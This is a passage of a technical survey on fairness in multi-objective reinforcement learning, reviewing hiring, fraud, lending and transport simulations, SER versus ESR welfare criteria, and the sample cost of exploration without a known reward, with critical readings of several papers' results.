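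This works because the learners are *off-policy*, which means they can learn from actions they would not have chosen. An action proposed by another learner counts as exploration. Each learner predicts the probability of each combination of returns, not just the average, so that it can maximise welfare within each run.

Chouaki and colleagues tested the method with five criteria on the fruit tree used to test Envelope Q-learning, this time with 128 leaves and two nutrients. The shared method used 500,000 steps in total for all five criteria, while the same learner without sharing used 500,000 for each criterion, and two earlier algorithms, MOCAC and EUPG, used a million for each. The table shows the score of the best policy each method found in five runs (higher is better).

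| Criterion | Shared | Separate | MOCAC | EUPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 0.8521 | 0.8548 | 0.8852 | 0.8852 |
| Lowest value | 0.4805 | 0.4785 | 0.2849 | 0.4708 |
| Product | 0.3604 | 0.3604 | 0.1348 | 0.2963 |
| GGF | 0.4890 | 0.4861 | 0.4808 | 0.4817 |
| Distance from an ideal point | −4.5129 | −4.3306 | −4.3781 | −4.3524 |

The shared method used a fifth as much experience as separate training, with little loss in quality. It ranked first on the lowest value and the GGF, tied on the product, and ranked last on the other two criteria. Many of the gaps are small, and the scores come from the best of five runs, so they don't show how reliable each method is.

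The method could reduce the computation needed to build a portfolio if a planner fixed a list of p values in advance, but it could not choose the values one after another as the line search does. It is also limited to a few objectives, because the number of return combinations each learner must predict grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

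## What if fairness measures are added as objectives?

In the methods described so far, each objective is what one group gets, and fairness is judged from the resulting value vector. Some researchers instead make the agent's main task one objective and add another for each measure of fairness. The front then shows how much performance is lost at each level of fairness.

A planner could apply this design to the eight lines by scoring each line on its total and on the gap between its highest and lowest shares. The new front would consist of A (total 18, gap 8), D (total 17, gap 5), B (total 16, gap 3) and C (total 15, gap 0). E drops out because it has the same total as B but a larger gap of 5.

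The new front happens to match the Lorenz set. But a gap measure can also keep an equal line on the front when another line is better for everyone. This would happen to H if C's shares were slightly uneven.

### Measuring fairness over past decisions

The main reason to accept this drawback is that some kinds of fairness depend on more than what each group receives. A company may have to prove, for example, that it hires qualified men and women at the same rate. *A Multi-objective Framework For Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cimpean, Jonker et al., 2023) presents a framework for such cases with six fairness notions, and *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan et al., 2025) extends it to seven. Both versions add to the decision problem a feedback signal that can show the agent whether a decision was correct. The framework stores every state, action, reward and feedback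 signal in a *history* and calculates fairness from it.

Suppose the history covers 20 male applicants, 10 of them qualified, and 20 female applicants, 5 of them qualified. The company hires 8 qualified and 2 unqualified men, and 4 qualified and 3 unqualified women. Each of FAReL's five group fairness notions compares one percentage between the groups. The score is minus the difference, so 0 is perfectly fair.

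| Notion | What it compares | Men | Women | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | share of applicants hired | 50% | 35% | −0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | share of qualified applicants hired | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Predictive equality | share of unqualified applicants hired | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Overall accuracy equality | share of correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Predictive parity | share of hires who are qualified | 80% | 57% | −0.23 |

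The company is fair by three notions of fairness and unfair by two, because fewer of the women are qualified. It could achieve statistical parity by hiring three more unqualified women, but predictive equality would then fall to −0.2 and predictive parity to −0.4. Cimpean and colleagues warn that people could later use the weaker performance of such hires to justify hiring more men.

The other two notions compare individuals. The *consistency* notion compares each decision with the average decision for the five most similar people. If the company rejects an applicant but hires four of the five most similar ones, the difference is 0.8. *Individual fairness* compares every pair of people and the probabilities with which the agent would hire them. In the 2023 version, the treatment of two people may differ by no more than the people themselves do. FAReL turns this into a score:

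individual fairness = average over all pairs of (similarity − difference in treatment) − 1

In most of the experiments, similarity is 1 for two people with the same non-sensitive features and falls towards 0 as they differ more. The formula, at least as printed, is flawed because the agent can't change how similar the applicants are, so it can raise the score only by treating everyone alike, including people with very different qualifications.

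### Turning the measures into rewards

The scores are extra entries in the reward vector, and the agent tries to keep their sum over a run close to 0. Unlike an ordinary reward, each score depends on earlier decisions. Suppose the company has hired three of four men and one of four women, and the next applicant is a woman. Hiring her changes the score for statistical parity to −0.35, while rejecting her changes it to −0.55. If the company had instead hired one of four men and three of four women, hiring her would change the score to −0.55 and rejecting her would change it to −0.35.

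The agent therefore needs some information about the past. In the hiring problem, the state contains the applicant's features and the team's combined skills, but not whom the company recently rejected. Cimpean and colleagues train Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), whose target return supplies part of this information.

Storing the whole history would make the calculation too slow, since individual fairness requires 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 people. The framework therefore uses a sliding window of recent decisions. A short window doesn't guarantee fairness over a longer period, but with a long one, the agent may choose actions mainly to make up for old decisions. The window mattered more in fraud detection than in hiring, where it mainly affected the individual fairness notions.

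Exploration also affects which fairness measures can be calculated, because a company finds out how well people work only if it hires them. If an agent rejects every woman, it never learns which of them were qualified, so nobody can calculate equal opportunity from its history. Statistical parity doesn't require this feedback, and predictive parity requires it only for the people hired. The experiments don't show how well the framework works when feedback is missing, because the simulation supplies the correct decision for every applicant.

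### Hiring a team of 100

In the hiring simulation, the agent builds and maintains a team of 100 people. It sees up to 1,000 applicants per run, one at a time, whose features are based on Belgian population statistics. A noisy score from −1 to 1 estimates how much each applicant would improve the team, and hiring is correct if the score is at least 0.5. The agent earns the score minus 0.5 for hiring an applicant and 0.5 minus the score for rejecting one.

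Cimpean and colleagues trained PCN for 500,000 steps on each combination of objectives, with ten random seeds. Their benchmark was 46.5, the highest reward of an agent trained for reward alone. Each row below shows one policy. If training used a single objective, it is the policy that did best on that objective, and if training used three, it is the policy with the highest reward.

| Trained for | Reward below benchmark | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Individual fairness | Consistency |
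|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.0 | −1.1 | −2.2 | −135.2 | −92.2 |
| Statistical parity | 39.6 | −0.3 | −6.2 | −52.7 | −76.6 |
| Individual fairness | 33.1 | −1.1 | −4.2 | −30.8 | −54.2 |
| Consistency | 31.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −101.8 | −0.2 |
| Reward, statistical parity, individual fairness | 20.9 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −76.8 | −47.9 |
| Reward, equal opportunity, consistency | 17.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −82.7 | −42.9 |

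Fairness between men and women required giving up almost no reward in this simulation. The policy trained only for reward already had a statistical parity score of −1.1, summed over a whole run. This is probably because the simulation scores applicants on skills that men and women have to a similar degree, so the result may not carry over to companies where qualifications differ between groups.

The conflicts involve the individual notions. Policies trained for individual fairness alone earned 32 to 42 points less than the benchmark, as one would expect if the score rewards treating everyone alike. The two individual notions also conflict with each other. Policies trained for consistency scored between −0.2 and −3.0 on it but worse than −100 on individual fairness. Cimpean and colleagues point out that consistency depends only on the decision, while individual fairness depends on the probabilities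 behind it. An agent that hires one applicant with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.99 may hire both, which is consistent but still counts as unequal treatment under individual fairness.

The paper describes the loss of performance as minor, but its figures don't support this. In the table, even the best policy trained for reward and fairness together is 17.1 points below the benchmark, a loss of 37 per cent.

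They also tested what happens when the reward itself is biased, for instance by adding 0.1 for men in a population where 70 per cent of applicants are men. They conclude that the agent still learns fair policies. However, in five of the ten policies they list for this case, statistical parity, equal opportunity, predictive equality and consistency are all exactly 0, while overall accuracy equality and predictive parity have identical scores. Hiring every applicant would produce this pattern, since the share of correct decisions would then equal the share of hires who are qualified. These policies are also 27 to 37 points below the benchmark, so their fairness probably comes from hiring everyone.

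In the 2023 experiments, Cimpean and colleagues reduced the share of foreign women among applicants from 19 to 5 per cent. In teams of 20, group fairness stayed high but individual fairness fell slightly. A company could reject every foreign woman and still hire equal shares of men and women, so a comparison by gender alone would not reveal this. Comparing every combination of gender and nationality would, but each comparison could require another objective.

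### Checking card payments

In the fraud simulation, the agent decides which online card payments need a second authentication. A run covers one week and up to 1,000 payments, of which about 10 per cent are fraudulent. The agent gains a point for each successful genuine payment and loses one for each missed fraud or cancelled payment. Too many checks also drive customers away. The groups are customers from two continents with different fraud rates.

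The fairness notions conflict much more in this problem. The next table shows four policies that Cimpean and colleagues obtained by training for reward, statistical parity and individual fairness together. Losses are relative to the first policy.

| Policy | Reward lost | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 0 | −25.6 | −42.3 | −228.4 |
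| Best predictive parity | 89 | −19.6 | −57.7 | −9.9 |
| Best equal opportunity | 189 | −18.6 | −18.6 | −160.4 |
| Best statistical parity | 198 | −6.2 | −30.4 | −84.8 |

A different policy scores best on each fairness notion, and the one with the best statistical parity scores 198 points, or 22 per cent, below the benchmark of 906. Much of the conflict between the notions arises because the fraud rates differ, just as the shares of qualified men and women differed in the small hiring example.

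The policy with the highest reward appears in all four combinations of objectives and in training for reward alone, with fairness scores identical to five decimals. Separate training runs are unlikely to produce such a match, so the policy may come from the random runs that PCN starts with. If so, training found no policy with a higher reward.

Individual fairness scores also seemed to depend heavily on the measure of similarity. One policy scored −148 with two of the measures and −681 with the third, Bray-Curtis. Cimpean and colleagues take this as a reason to choose the measure carefully, but much of the gap may come from a reversed scale. Bray-Curtis is a distance, so it gives 0 for identical people, while the other two are similarities and give 1. Those two always agree because their printed formulas are mathematically the same.

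### Equality without making people worse off

All these notions judge decisions, but a fair decision can still harm the person it concerns, as when a borrower gets a loan and can't repay it. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, therefore measure fairness by what happens to people's *qualification*, such as their credit score. Their agent, a lender, receives three rewards:

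- the lender's profit
- the sum of the two groups' qualifications
- the reduction in the accumulated gap between the groups

The second reward, the sum of the groups' average credit scores, prevents the problem with line H. Suppose the averages are 600 and 700. An agent rewarded only for equality gains 100 points of reward by lowering the second group to 600. If the sum and the gap have equal weight, the agent gains nothing by doing this, because the sum also falls by 100.

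The sum of two numbers minus the gap between them is twice the smaller number. So with equal weights on the second and third rewards and no discounting, the agent maximises profit plus a multiple of the worse-off group's qualification, which is a version of max-min. No policy earns more profit than the most profitable one, so the agent prefers another policy only if its smaller qualification is at least as high. The group that was worse off under the most profitable policy therefore can't end up less qualified. Blandin and Kash also prove that at least one group is unharmed whenever the sum has at least as much weight as the gap.

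They tested this in a small simulation with two loan decisions and credit scores of 0, 1 or 2. In one scenario, the disadvantaged group's credit score fell even after it repaid a loan. A competing method maximised profit while keeping the credit scores of qualified applicants in the two groups within 0.05 of each other. It harmed both groups because it made poor decisions about the advantaged group to lower that group's credit scores. Several versions of the three-part reward improved the scores of both groups.

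Blandin and Kash fix the weights before training, so each training run produces one policy. They note that a practitioner could keep the three rewards separate and learn several policies at once with a multi-objective method. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* similarly treats the decision-maker's utility and the benefit to individuals as separate objectives.

### Fair decisions against fair outcomes

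Equal decisions can lead to unequal results. A training programme might admit men and women at the same rate, but people with caring duties or no transport may benefit less. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, measure the unfairness of both decisions and results. *Action unfairness* is the average squared difference between the groups' chances of admission, and *outcome unfairness* is the average squared difference between their expected results. Both compare people with the same recorded characteristics. A counterfactual version allows for the effect of group membership on those characteristics. For example, it might compare a woman who scored 59 on an admission test with the man she would have been, who might have scored 50.

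Both measures can be 0 only if neither group does better than the other both when admitted and when rejected, which is the exact condition Bian and colleagues give. Suppose women have a 60 per cent chance of a job if admitted and 20 per cent if not, while men have 40 and 30 per cent. Admitting everyone with probability 1/3 gives both groups a 33 per cent chance of a job. But if women's chances were 50 and 20 per cent and men's 60 and 30, women would be 10 points behind at every common admission rate, and the programme would have to choose between equal admission rates and equal job chances.

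For such cases, Bian and colleagues compute a Pareto set over the two unfairness measures and select from it the policy with the highest value, such as the most revenue. They use a Tchebycheff function to find policies on the non-convex parts of the front. The method learns from existing records and handles single decisions, not sequences of decisions. The table shows some of the results, with gender as the sensitive feature.

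| Data | Policy | Value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance | highest value | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Car insurance | double fairness | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Business training | highest value | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Business training | double fairness | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Business training | action fairness only | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian customers but contain no premiums. Bian and colleagues generated the premiums with a formula that includes a gender-based surcharge, so they built part of the unfairness into the data. The business training data cover 335 students, and the value is the estimated share who later work in a start-up.

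In the second dataset, the policy trained only for action fairness is better on both fairness measures than the one the double-fairness method selected. If these estimates are right, the selected policy is not in the true Pareto set. The method could still select it because the method includes a tolerance for estimation error. Under the formula given for the insurance data, the tolerance for 335 people is about 0.26, which is larger than either of the policy's unfairness scores. A strict Pareto set would have excluded the selected policy, and the value might then have dropped from 0.22 to about 0.15. Making value a third objective would let the programme's managers see this trade-off and decide.

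### Which choices remain after training

Lorenz filters and added fairness objectives suit different problems. A Lorenz filter uses only what each group receives, so it needs no definition of a correct decision, but it can't detect whether a company hires unqualified men more readily than unqualified women. It also treats all groups alike, whereas an added objective can favour a named group. In the transport example, the front for total and gap contains only A, B, C and D. Adding group 3's share as a third objective brings back E, and adding group 1's share as a fourth brings back F and G.

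The planner has to think of these objectives before training. Cimpean and colleagues note that people can still calculate other fairness notions for a finished policy if the history contains the necessary information, but the agent has not searched for policies that do well on them. This made little difference in hiring, where the group notions mostly improved together. But in the 2023 fraud experiment, training for overall accuracy equality and predictive parity did not bring a similar improvement in equal opportunity.

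Training for every notion at once would avoid this problem, but the front can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. FAReL has seven notions, which with reward would make eight objectives. Its experiments combine at most three objectives, and each seed still produces more than 30 policies. Stakeholders therefore have to agree on a short list of notions before training, although they can decide later how much weight each one gets. If the list includes a gap between groups, it should also include what each group receives, so that people can recognise a policy like H.

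## Should fairness hold on average or in every run?

A policy's value vector can be balanced even when individual runs are unequal. Suppose one policy always gives two people 4 each. Another tosses a coin and gives 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so its value vector is (5, 5). Max-min applied to these averages favors the coin toss, but in every run one person gets nothing.

There are two ways to apply a welfare function W to R, the return vector of a run:

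- *Scalarised expected return* (SER) is W(E[R]). It averages the returns over all runs and then computes welfare.
- *Expected scalarised return* (ESR) is E[W(R)]. It computes welfare within each run and then averages the results.

| Policy | Returns | Value vector | Max-min under SER | Max-min under ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Certain | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

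If W is the total, the coin toss scores 10 and the certain policy scores 8 under both SER and ESR. The two differ only if W is non-linear and the returns vary between runs. The transport experiments involve no chance, so a single line has the same score under both. The scores differ once a city chooses a line by lottery, as in the earlier example with lines E and F.

### Who experiences the average?

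SER suits a service that the same people use repeatedly, because their gains and losses tend to even out. With a daily coin toss, the worse-off person has about 128 on average after 30 days, compared with 120 under the certain policy. The coin toss gives that person a higher average total from day 16 onward. Taking turns would be better still, giving each person 150 after 30 days.

ESR suits decisions that people face only once. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who undergoes a treatment once and therefore cares about that outcome, not the average over many patients.

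Fairness on average over many runs is not enough if people can't save a benefit for later. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-objective Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning using Expected Utility*, describe power plants that supply a city's districts. Every district needs enough electricity each day, and a surplus on Monday does not make up for a blackout on Tuesday. Sometimes the choice between SER and ESR depends on the law. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, recommend SER for a power plant with an annual pollution limit and ESR for one that pays a fine for every day above the limit.

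ESR has a weakness when the benefit can't be divided. Suppose two patients need the same donor organ. Whether a hospital always chooses patient 1 or tosses a coin, one patient gets nothing, so the minimum benefit is 0 in every run and ESR ranks the two policies equally. SER ranks the coin toss higher because its value vector is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0). *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise points out that ESR gives no incentive to spread the chances evenly when rewards are mutually exclusive. Averages can therefore be the right basis even for a one-off decision, if equal chances are the best anyone can offer.

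### Why a set of averages can lack the best policy

A learner that stores only value vectors compares (5, 5) with (4, 4) and deletes the policy that always returns (4, 4). A city that later asks for fairness in every run can no longer choose that policy. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* gives a similar medical example. One treatment scores either (1, 0) or (0, 1) for effectiveness and comfort, with equal probability, while another always scores (0.45, 0.45). The first treatment's average, (0.5, 0.5), dominates the second's. But a patient who judges each outcome by the product of the two scores always gets 0 from the first treatment and 0.2025 from the second.

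The convex coverage set can also omit the best policy under ESR. In a two-step example from *AETDICE*, an even mix of two actions that each favor a different objective has the highest product of average returns, 25, but the product within each run is 9. A third action has a product of 16 by both measures, so it is best under ESR, but no weighted sum selects it.

The stored vectors don't capture the difference, since a policy that gives both people 5 every time would also have the vector (5, 5). Hayes, Verstraeten and their co-workers therefore store the whole *return distribution*, which lists the possible return vectors and their probabilities. They compare distributions by *first-order stochastic dominance*. Policy X dominates policy Y if, for every pair of thresholds, X is no more likely than Y to leave both people at or below their thresholds.

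Neither policy in the coin-toss example dominates the other, so both stay in the set. If the two people's thresholds are 3 and 10, the coin toss leaves both people at or below their thresholds half the time, while the certain policy never does. If both thresholds are 4, the certain policy always leaves both people at or below their thresholds, while the coin toss never does.

*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* uses a slightly stricter version of this test to define the *distributional undominated set*. This set contains the whole Pareto front, so it keeps every choice that SER might require. For ESR, both articles prove this guarantee only for criteria under which one person's gain never becomes more valuable when the other person has more. The sum of logarithms meets this condition, but the minimum and the product do not. Under the product, for example, an extra point for one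 person is worth more if the other has 10 than if the other has 1.

This gap matters for fairness, as two policies with even odds show:

| Policy | Returns | Average minimum | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | (11, 1) or (1, 11) | 1 | 11 |
| Y | (10, 10) or (0, 0) | 5 | 50 |

X dominates Y by the threshold test, so the filter deletes Y, even though Y treats both people equally in every run and scores higher on both criteria. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fairness in Cooperative Multi-agent Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning using the Expected Scalarized Return* that Nash welfare can violate Pareto dominance under ESR, and they suggest stochastic dominance as a more suitable rule. The example shows that Nash welfare can violate this version of stochastic dominance too.

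A different test avoids the problem by comparing how likely each policy is to lift both people above every pair of thresholds. X never gives both people more than 5, while Y does so half the time, so X no longer dominates Y. This test is safe for max-min because the average minimum is the chance that both people get more than s, added up over all levels s. A similar argument covers the product. Hayes and colleagues treat the two tests as interchangeable, which is correct for one objective but not for two.

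Under ESR, the exact scale of a formula also matters. The product and its logarithm rank value vectors in the same order, but the average product favours Y, while the average logarithm favours X because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A council that asks for Nash welfare in every run therefore has to say whether it means the product or the logarithm.

Storing distributions takes a lot of memory. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* extends Pareto Q-learning to distributions and tests the extended algorithm on random problems with two objectives. The table shows averages over five problems of each size.

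| States | Steps per run | Learning time | Undominated distributions | Share on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 minute | 13 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 372 | 6% |
| 15 | 7 | 17 hours | 639 | 3% |

A further filter removes distributions dominated by a mixture of others, but about half of the set remains in the largest problems. Choosing the ESR criterion after training therefore means keeping hundreds of policies even in a problem with 15 states, while the Pareto front has only about twenty.

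### Remembering what each person has received

A planner who already knows the per-run criterion needs only one policy, but like FN-MDQ, it has to take accrued rewards into account. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, show how to calculate the best policy correctly. Let V(s, R, t) be the highest average welfare the agent can reach from state s if it has accrued R and has t of its T steps left. At the end of the run, V(s, R, 0) = W(R). Before that,

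V(s, R, t) = maxₐ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s, a), t − 1)

The recursion works backwards from the end of the run, like ordinary planning, but it applies the welfare function only once, to the final total.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with a taxi that serves neighbourhoods A and B. A ride within either neighbourhood takes one step and earns 1 for that neighbourhood, while driving to the other takes one step and earns nothing. If the taxi starts in A with three steps, its undominated totals are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). To reach (1, 1), which has the highest product, it must serve A on the first step and leave A on the second. The taxi is in A both times, so a policy that depends only on location can do this only by chance.

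Even if all rewards are known, the accrued reward can take an enormous number of values. The researchers' algorithm, *Reward-Aware Value Iteration* (RAVI), rounds each entry down to a multiple of α. For d objectives, its running time is proportional to

|S|² |A| (T/α)^d

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Fan and colleagues had left open how closely an algorithm could approximate the best welfare. Peng and colleagues prove that RAVI comes within any chosen error ε if α is small enough and the welfare function is smooth, meaning that small changes in reward cause only small changes in welfare.

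The guarantee requires a lot of computation. For the sum of ln(vᵢ + 1), a smoothed version of Nash welfare, the number of possible values per objective, T/α, becomes T²d²/ε. With 100 steps (T) and an error of 0.1 (ε), two objectives (d = 2) have 400,000 possible values each, or 160 billion combinations. Three objectives have over 700 million billion combinations. The experiments used α = 1, which allows about 10,000 combinations for two objectives and 10 billion for five. A graphics processor made the calculation about 560 times as fast.

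In the main test, a taxi on a grid of 225 cells served two to five routes for 100 steps. The table compares RAVI with Fan and colleagues' learning algorithm and with a method that serves the routes in turn for equal periods. Higher values are better.

| Criterion | Routes | RAVI | Equal turns | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 2 | 7.56 | 6.41 | 5.34 |
| | 3 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 2.80 |
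| | 4 | 2.19 | 1.12 | 1.60 |
| | 5 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| Max-min | 2 | 3.00 | 4.07 | 0.39 |
| | 3 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| | 4 | 1.70 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| | 5 | 1.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A policy trained on equal weights scored 0 throughout because it neglected at least one route. RAVI did best on the geometric mean but scored lower than equal turns on max-min with two routes. Its max-min policy there is clearly not the best one, because for p = −10 RAVI found a policy with a p-mean of 5.28, which is possible only if the worse-off route gets at least 4.9. The guarantee does not apply with such coarse rounding.

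The test also has no random transitions, so it shows the value of memory but not how well RAVI protects people from bad luck. Peng and colleagues extend the guarantee to agents that must first learn the transition probabilities, but did not test the extension. Their theory requires each action's reward to be fixed, because the average of a random reward does not determine average welfare.

RAVI is a single-policy method, so each new criterion requires a new calculation.

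### Fairness in every run for teams

When several agents work together, each may know only what it has delivered itself. *Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs for the Expected Scalarised Returns with Generative Flow Models* (2022) uses return distributions for such teams. Chouaki and colleagues instead train one policy per agent for a fixed criterion, Nash welfare within each run.

Their 2025 abstract introduced the algorithm, *Dec-EUPG*. Each agent chooses actions based on its own observations and the team's accrued return. After a run, the algorithm multiplies the team's final returns together and adjusts every agent's policy to make actions from runs with a high product more likely. Unlike RAVI, Dec-EUPG needs no model of the environment.

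Agents working separately may not have access to the team's accrued return. In the 2026 article, each agent sends the amount it has delivered to others within range and adds the amounts it receives to its own total. In a test with random rewards, this version scored lower than the one with full information but higher than one that ignored past returns.

The main tests involve delivering goods to different types of household on a grid of 100 cells. Two agents with two deliveries each can serve two types equally, for a product of 4, and Dec-EUPG came close to this. Three agents with three deliveries each can reach these products:

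| Deliveries by household type | Product |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 1 | 16 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 24 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 27 |

Dec-EUPG averaged about 25 after up to four million training steps. Chouaki and colleagues conclude that its policies must distribute the goods fairly, because no unequal distribution exceeds 24. That would follow if 25 were the score of a single run, but an average of 25 can include unequal runs. If a third of the runs ended with (3, 3, 3) and the rest with (4, 3, 2), the average would also be 25. Discounting lowers the scores, so the share of equal runs may be much higher than a third, but only the results of individual runs could show that fairness held every time.

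Dec-EUPG also did best in a simulation where walking robots carry a package together and must balance distance against tilting the package. A decentralised version of another algorithm, MOCAC, did not improve on its initial policy in the delivery tasks, probably because each agent made its estimates without accounting for the other agents' actions. Chouaki and colleagues consider Dec-EUPG suitable only for small numbers of agents and objectives because it needs a lot of experience.

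### Fairness before the end of a run

A run can end fairly even if one party has waited much longer than the other. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. The table shows the running totals in thousands.

| Plan | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country first | (20, 0) | (40, 0) | (40, 20) | (40, 40) |
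| Equal shipments | (10, 10) | (20, 20) | (30, 30) | (40, 40) |

ESR ranks the plans equally because it depends only on the final totals. Adding up the lower total at the end of each month gives 60 for the first plan and 100 for the second. Alamdari and colleagues call this *periodic fairness*. They also define *anytime fairness*, measured at every step, and *bounded fairness*, measured at chosen events, such as every millionth dose.

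The FairQCM algorithm stores past allocations and also learns from hypothetical ones. In one test, a shop bakes 100 doughnuts one at a time and offers each to one of five customers, who may or may not be at the counter. After each step, FairQCM also calculates what the result would have been if the customers had already received different numbers of doughnuts. It can do this without running extra trials because past allocations don't affect who turns up. FairQCM achieved higher Nash welfare over the run than the other learning methods, and it also did best in a lending simulation that compared the number of loans to two groups.

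Fairness on average over time does not guarantee fairness at each step. In a simulation of health subsidies in *SCALES* (2022), a policy with a limit of 4 on average disparity met that limit overall but exceeded 4 at some steps. A policy with the same limit at each step stayed below 4 throughout. Cimpean and colleagues use a sliding window that drops old decisions entirely, whereas *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually giving older allocations less weight.

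### When several timescales matter

Some decisions need fairness or safety over several periods at once. Mertens and colleagues simulate three employees who share three tasks involving toxic substances. Harm can come from a high dose in one day, from the total over a 30-day run (the ESR criterion) or from the average over many runs (the SER criterion). The experiment compares policies trained to limit each kind of harm separately with policies trained to limit all three together.

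The ESR policy rotated the employees and kept everyone's monthly dose close to the limit of 400, although it sometimes exceeded the daily limit of 25. The SER policy protected the two more experienced employees and gave the least experienced one the worst work. The combined policy did this more often.

The simulated daily and monthly limits conflict. Apart from random variation, only the most experienced employee can do the most toxic task within the daily limit, at a dose of 17.5. Thirty such days add up to 525, well above the monthly limit. Mertens and colleagues conclude that the employer needs more staff or better protection, which might not be obvious from a single timescale. But their formula also contributes to the unequal result because it adds up S-shaped scores for the three employees. Once someone is far above the limit, further exposure hardly lowers the total. A max-min criterion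 would not reward sacrificing one person in this way.

Mertens and colleagues describe combining timescales as a gap in the literature, but *AETDICE*, from two months earlier, combines two of them with the formula G(E[F(R)]). F turns the returns of each run into several scores, and G measures the balance between the averages of those scores over many runs. An agency could use F to make each extra unit of return in a run count for less, and G to favour whoever does worst over many runs. The method learns from existing records, but the agency must choose both functions before training.

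## How much experience does it take to postpone the choice?

Learning a set of policies usually takes more resources than learning one. These resources are *interactions*, the steps the agent takes in the environment to gather experience; *computation*, the work of turning this experience into policies; and *storage*, the memory needed for the experience, the policies or a model of the environment. The number of interactions matters most when each run involves real patients or a real power plant. For a planned transport line, a computer can simulate every run, so interactions only add to the computation.

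### Exploring before anyone names a criterion

An agent that knows its reward can concentrate on the states that promise most of it. If people will only specify the reward later, the agent has to explore every state that might matter. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how many runs this takes. They require that for any reward specified afterwards, the agent can find a policy within ε of the best without further runs. For S states, A actions and H steps per run, with each reward between 0 and 1, the number of runs is roughly:

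- SAH²/ε² for one reward known in advance
- at least S²AH²/ε² for any reward specified afterwards

With 50 states, 5 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, the formulas give 100,000 and 5 million runs. The formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the ratio is informative, and it equals the number of states, here 50.

The ratio is this large because a known reward lets the agent summarise each action by one number, the average value of the states it leads to. If the reward could be anything, the agent needs the probability of reaching each of the S possible next states.

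The exploration method of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each state, train policies whose only reward is reaching that state.
2. Run a random mix of these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When someone specifies a reward, calculate a good policy from these estimates.

The method can neglect states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's average return. It needs up to about H⁵S²A/ε² runs, which is H³ times the lower limit. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, closed this gap for problems whose transition probabilities can change from step to step. They proved that any method needs at least about H³S²A/ε² runs, which the best existing algorithm achieves. Learning for one known reward takes about H³SA/ε² runs in such problems,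 so preparing for unknown rewards again takes S times as many.

### When only the weights are unknown

A city that postpones its fairness criterion usually knows what each group gains from each action and lacks only the formula that combines the gains, so it needs less than full reward-free exploration. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) studies this case for weighted sums. During exploration, the agent ignores the real objectives and earns a bonus for each action that shrinks the more often it has tried it, so it keeps moving to less familiar parts of the environment. After about min(d, S) × H³SA/ε² runs, where d is the number of objectives, it can plan for any weights. With 3 groups and 50 states, min(d, S) is 3.

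Wu and colleagues also stated a lower limit on the experience needed, which grows in proportion to d, the number of groups. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, points out that a lemma behind this limit does not hold as stated. The proof relies on a problem in which the agent has to tell good actions from bad ones, but when the weights are scaled as the lemma assumes, all the actions are almost equally good. The proof therefore does not show that the experience needed must grow in proportion to d.

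Wang's own result suggests that it grows much more slowly. It assumes a simulator that can be asked for the outcome of any action in any state, so the agent doesn't have to travel there first. For m objectives, the number of queries is about

SAH³/ε² × min(S, 1 + ln m)

where H is now 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of a run with discount factor γ. A single known reward costs SAH³/ε², so supporting all weights multiplies the cost by about 2.1 for three groups and 3.3 for ten. Wang also proved a lower limit that matches this formula up to logarithmic factors in the other quantities.

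The amount of experience required grows slowly because similar weights need similar data. The guarantee covers all weights at once, including weights that a council chooses after studying the results. But it is not suitable for planning how much data to collect, because the number of samples in the proof includes a constant of about a million.

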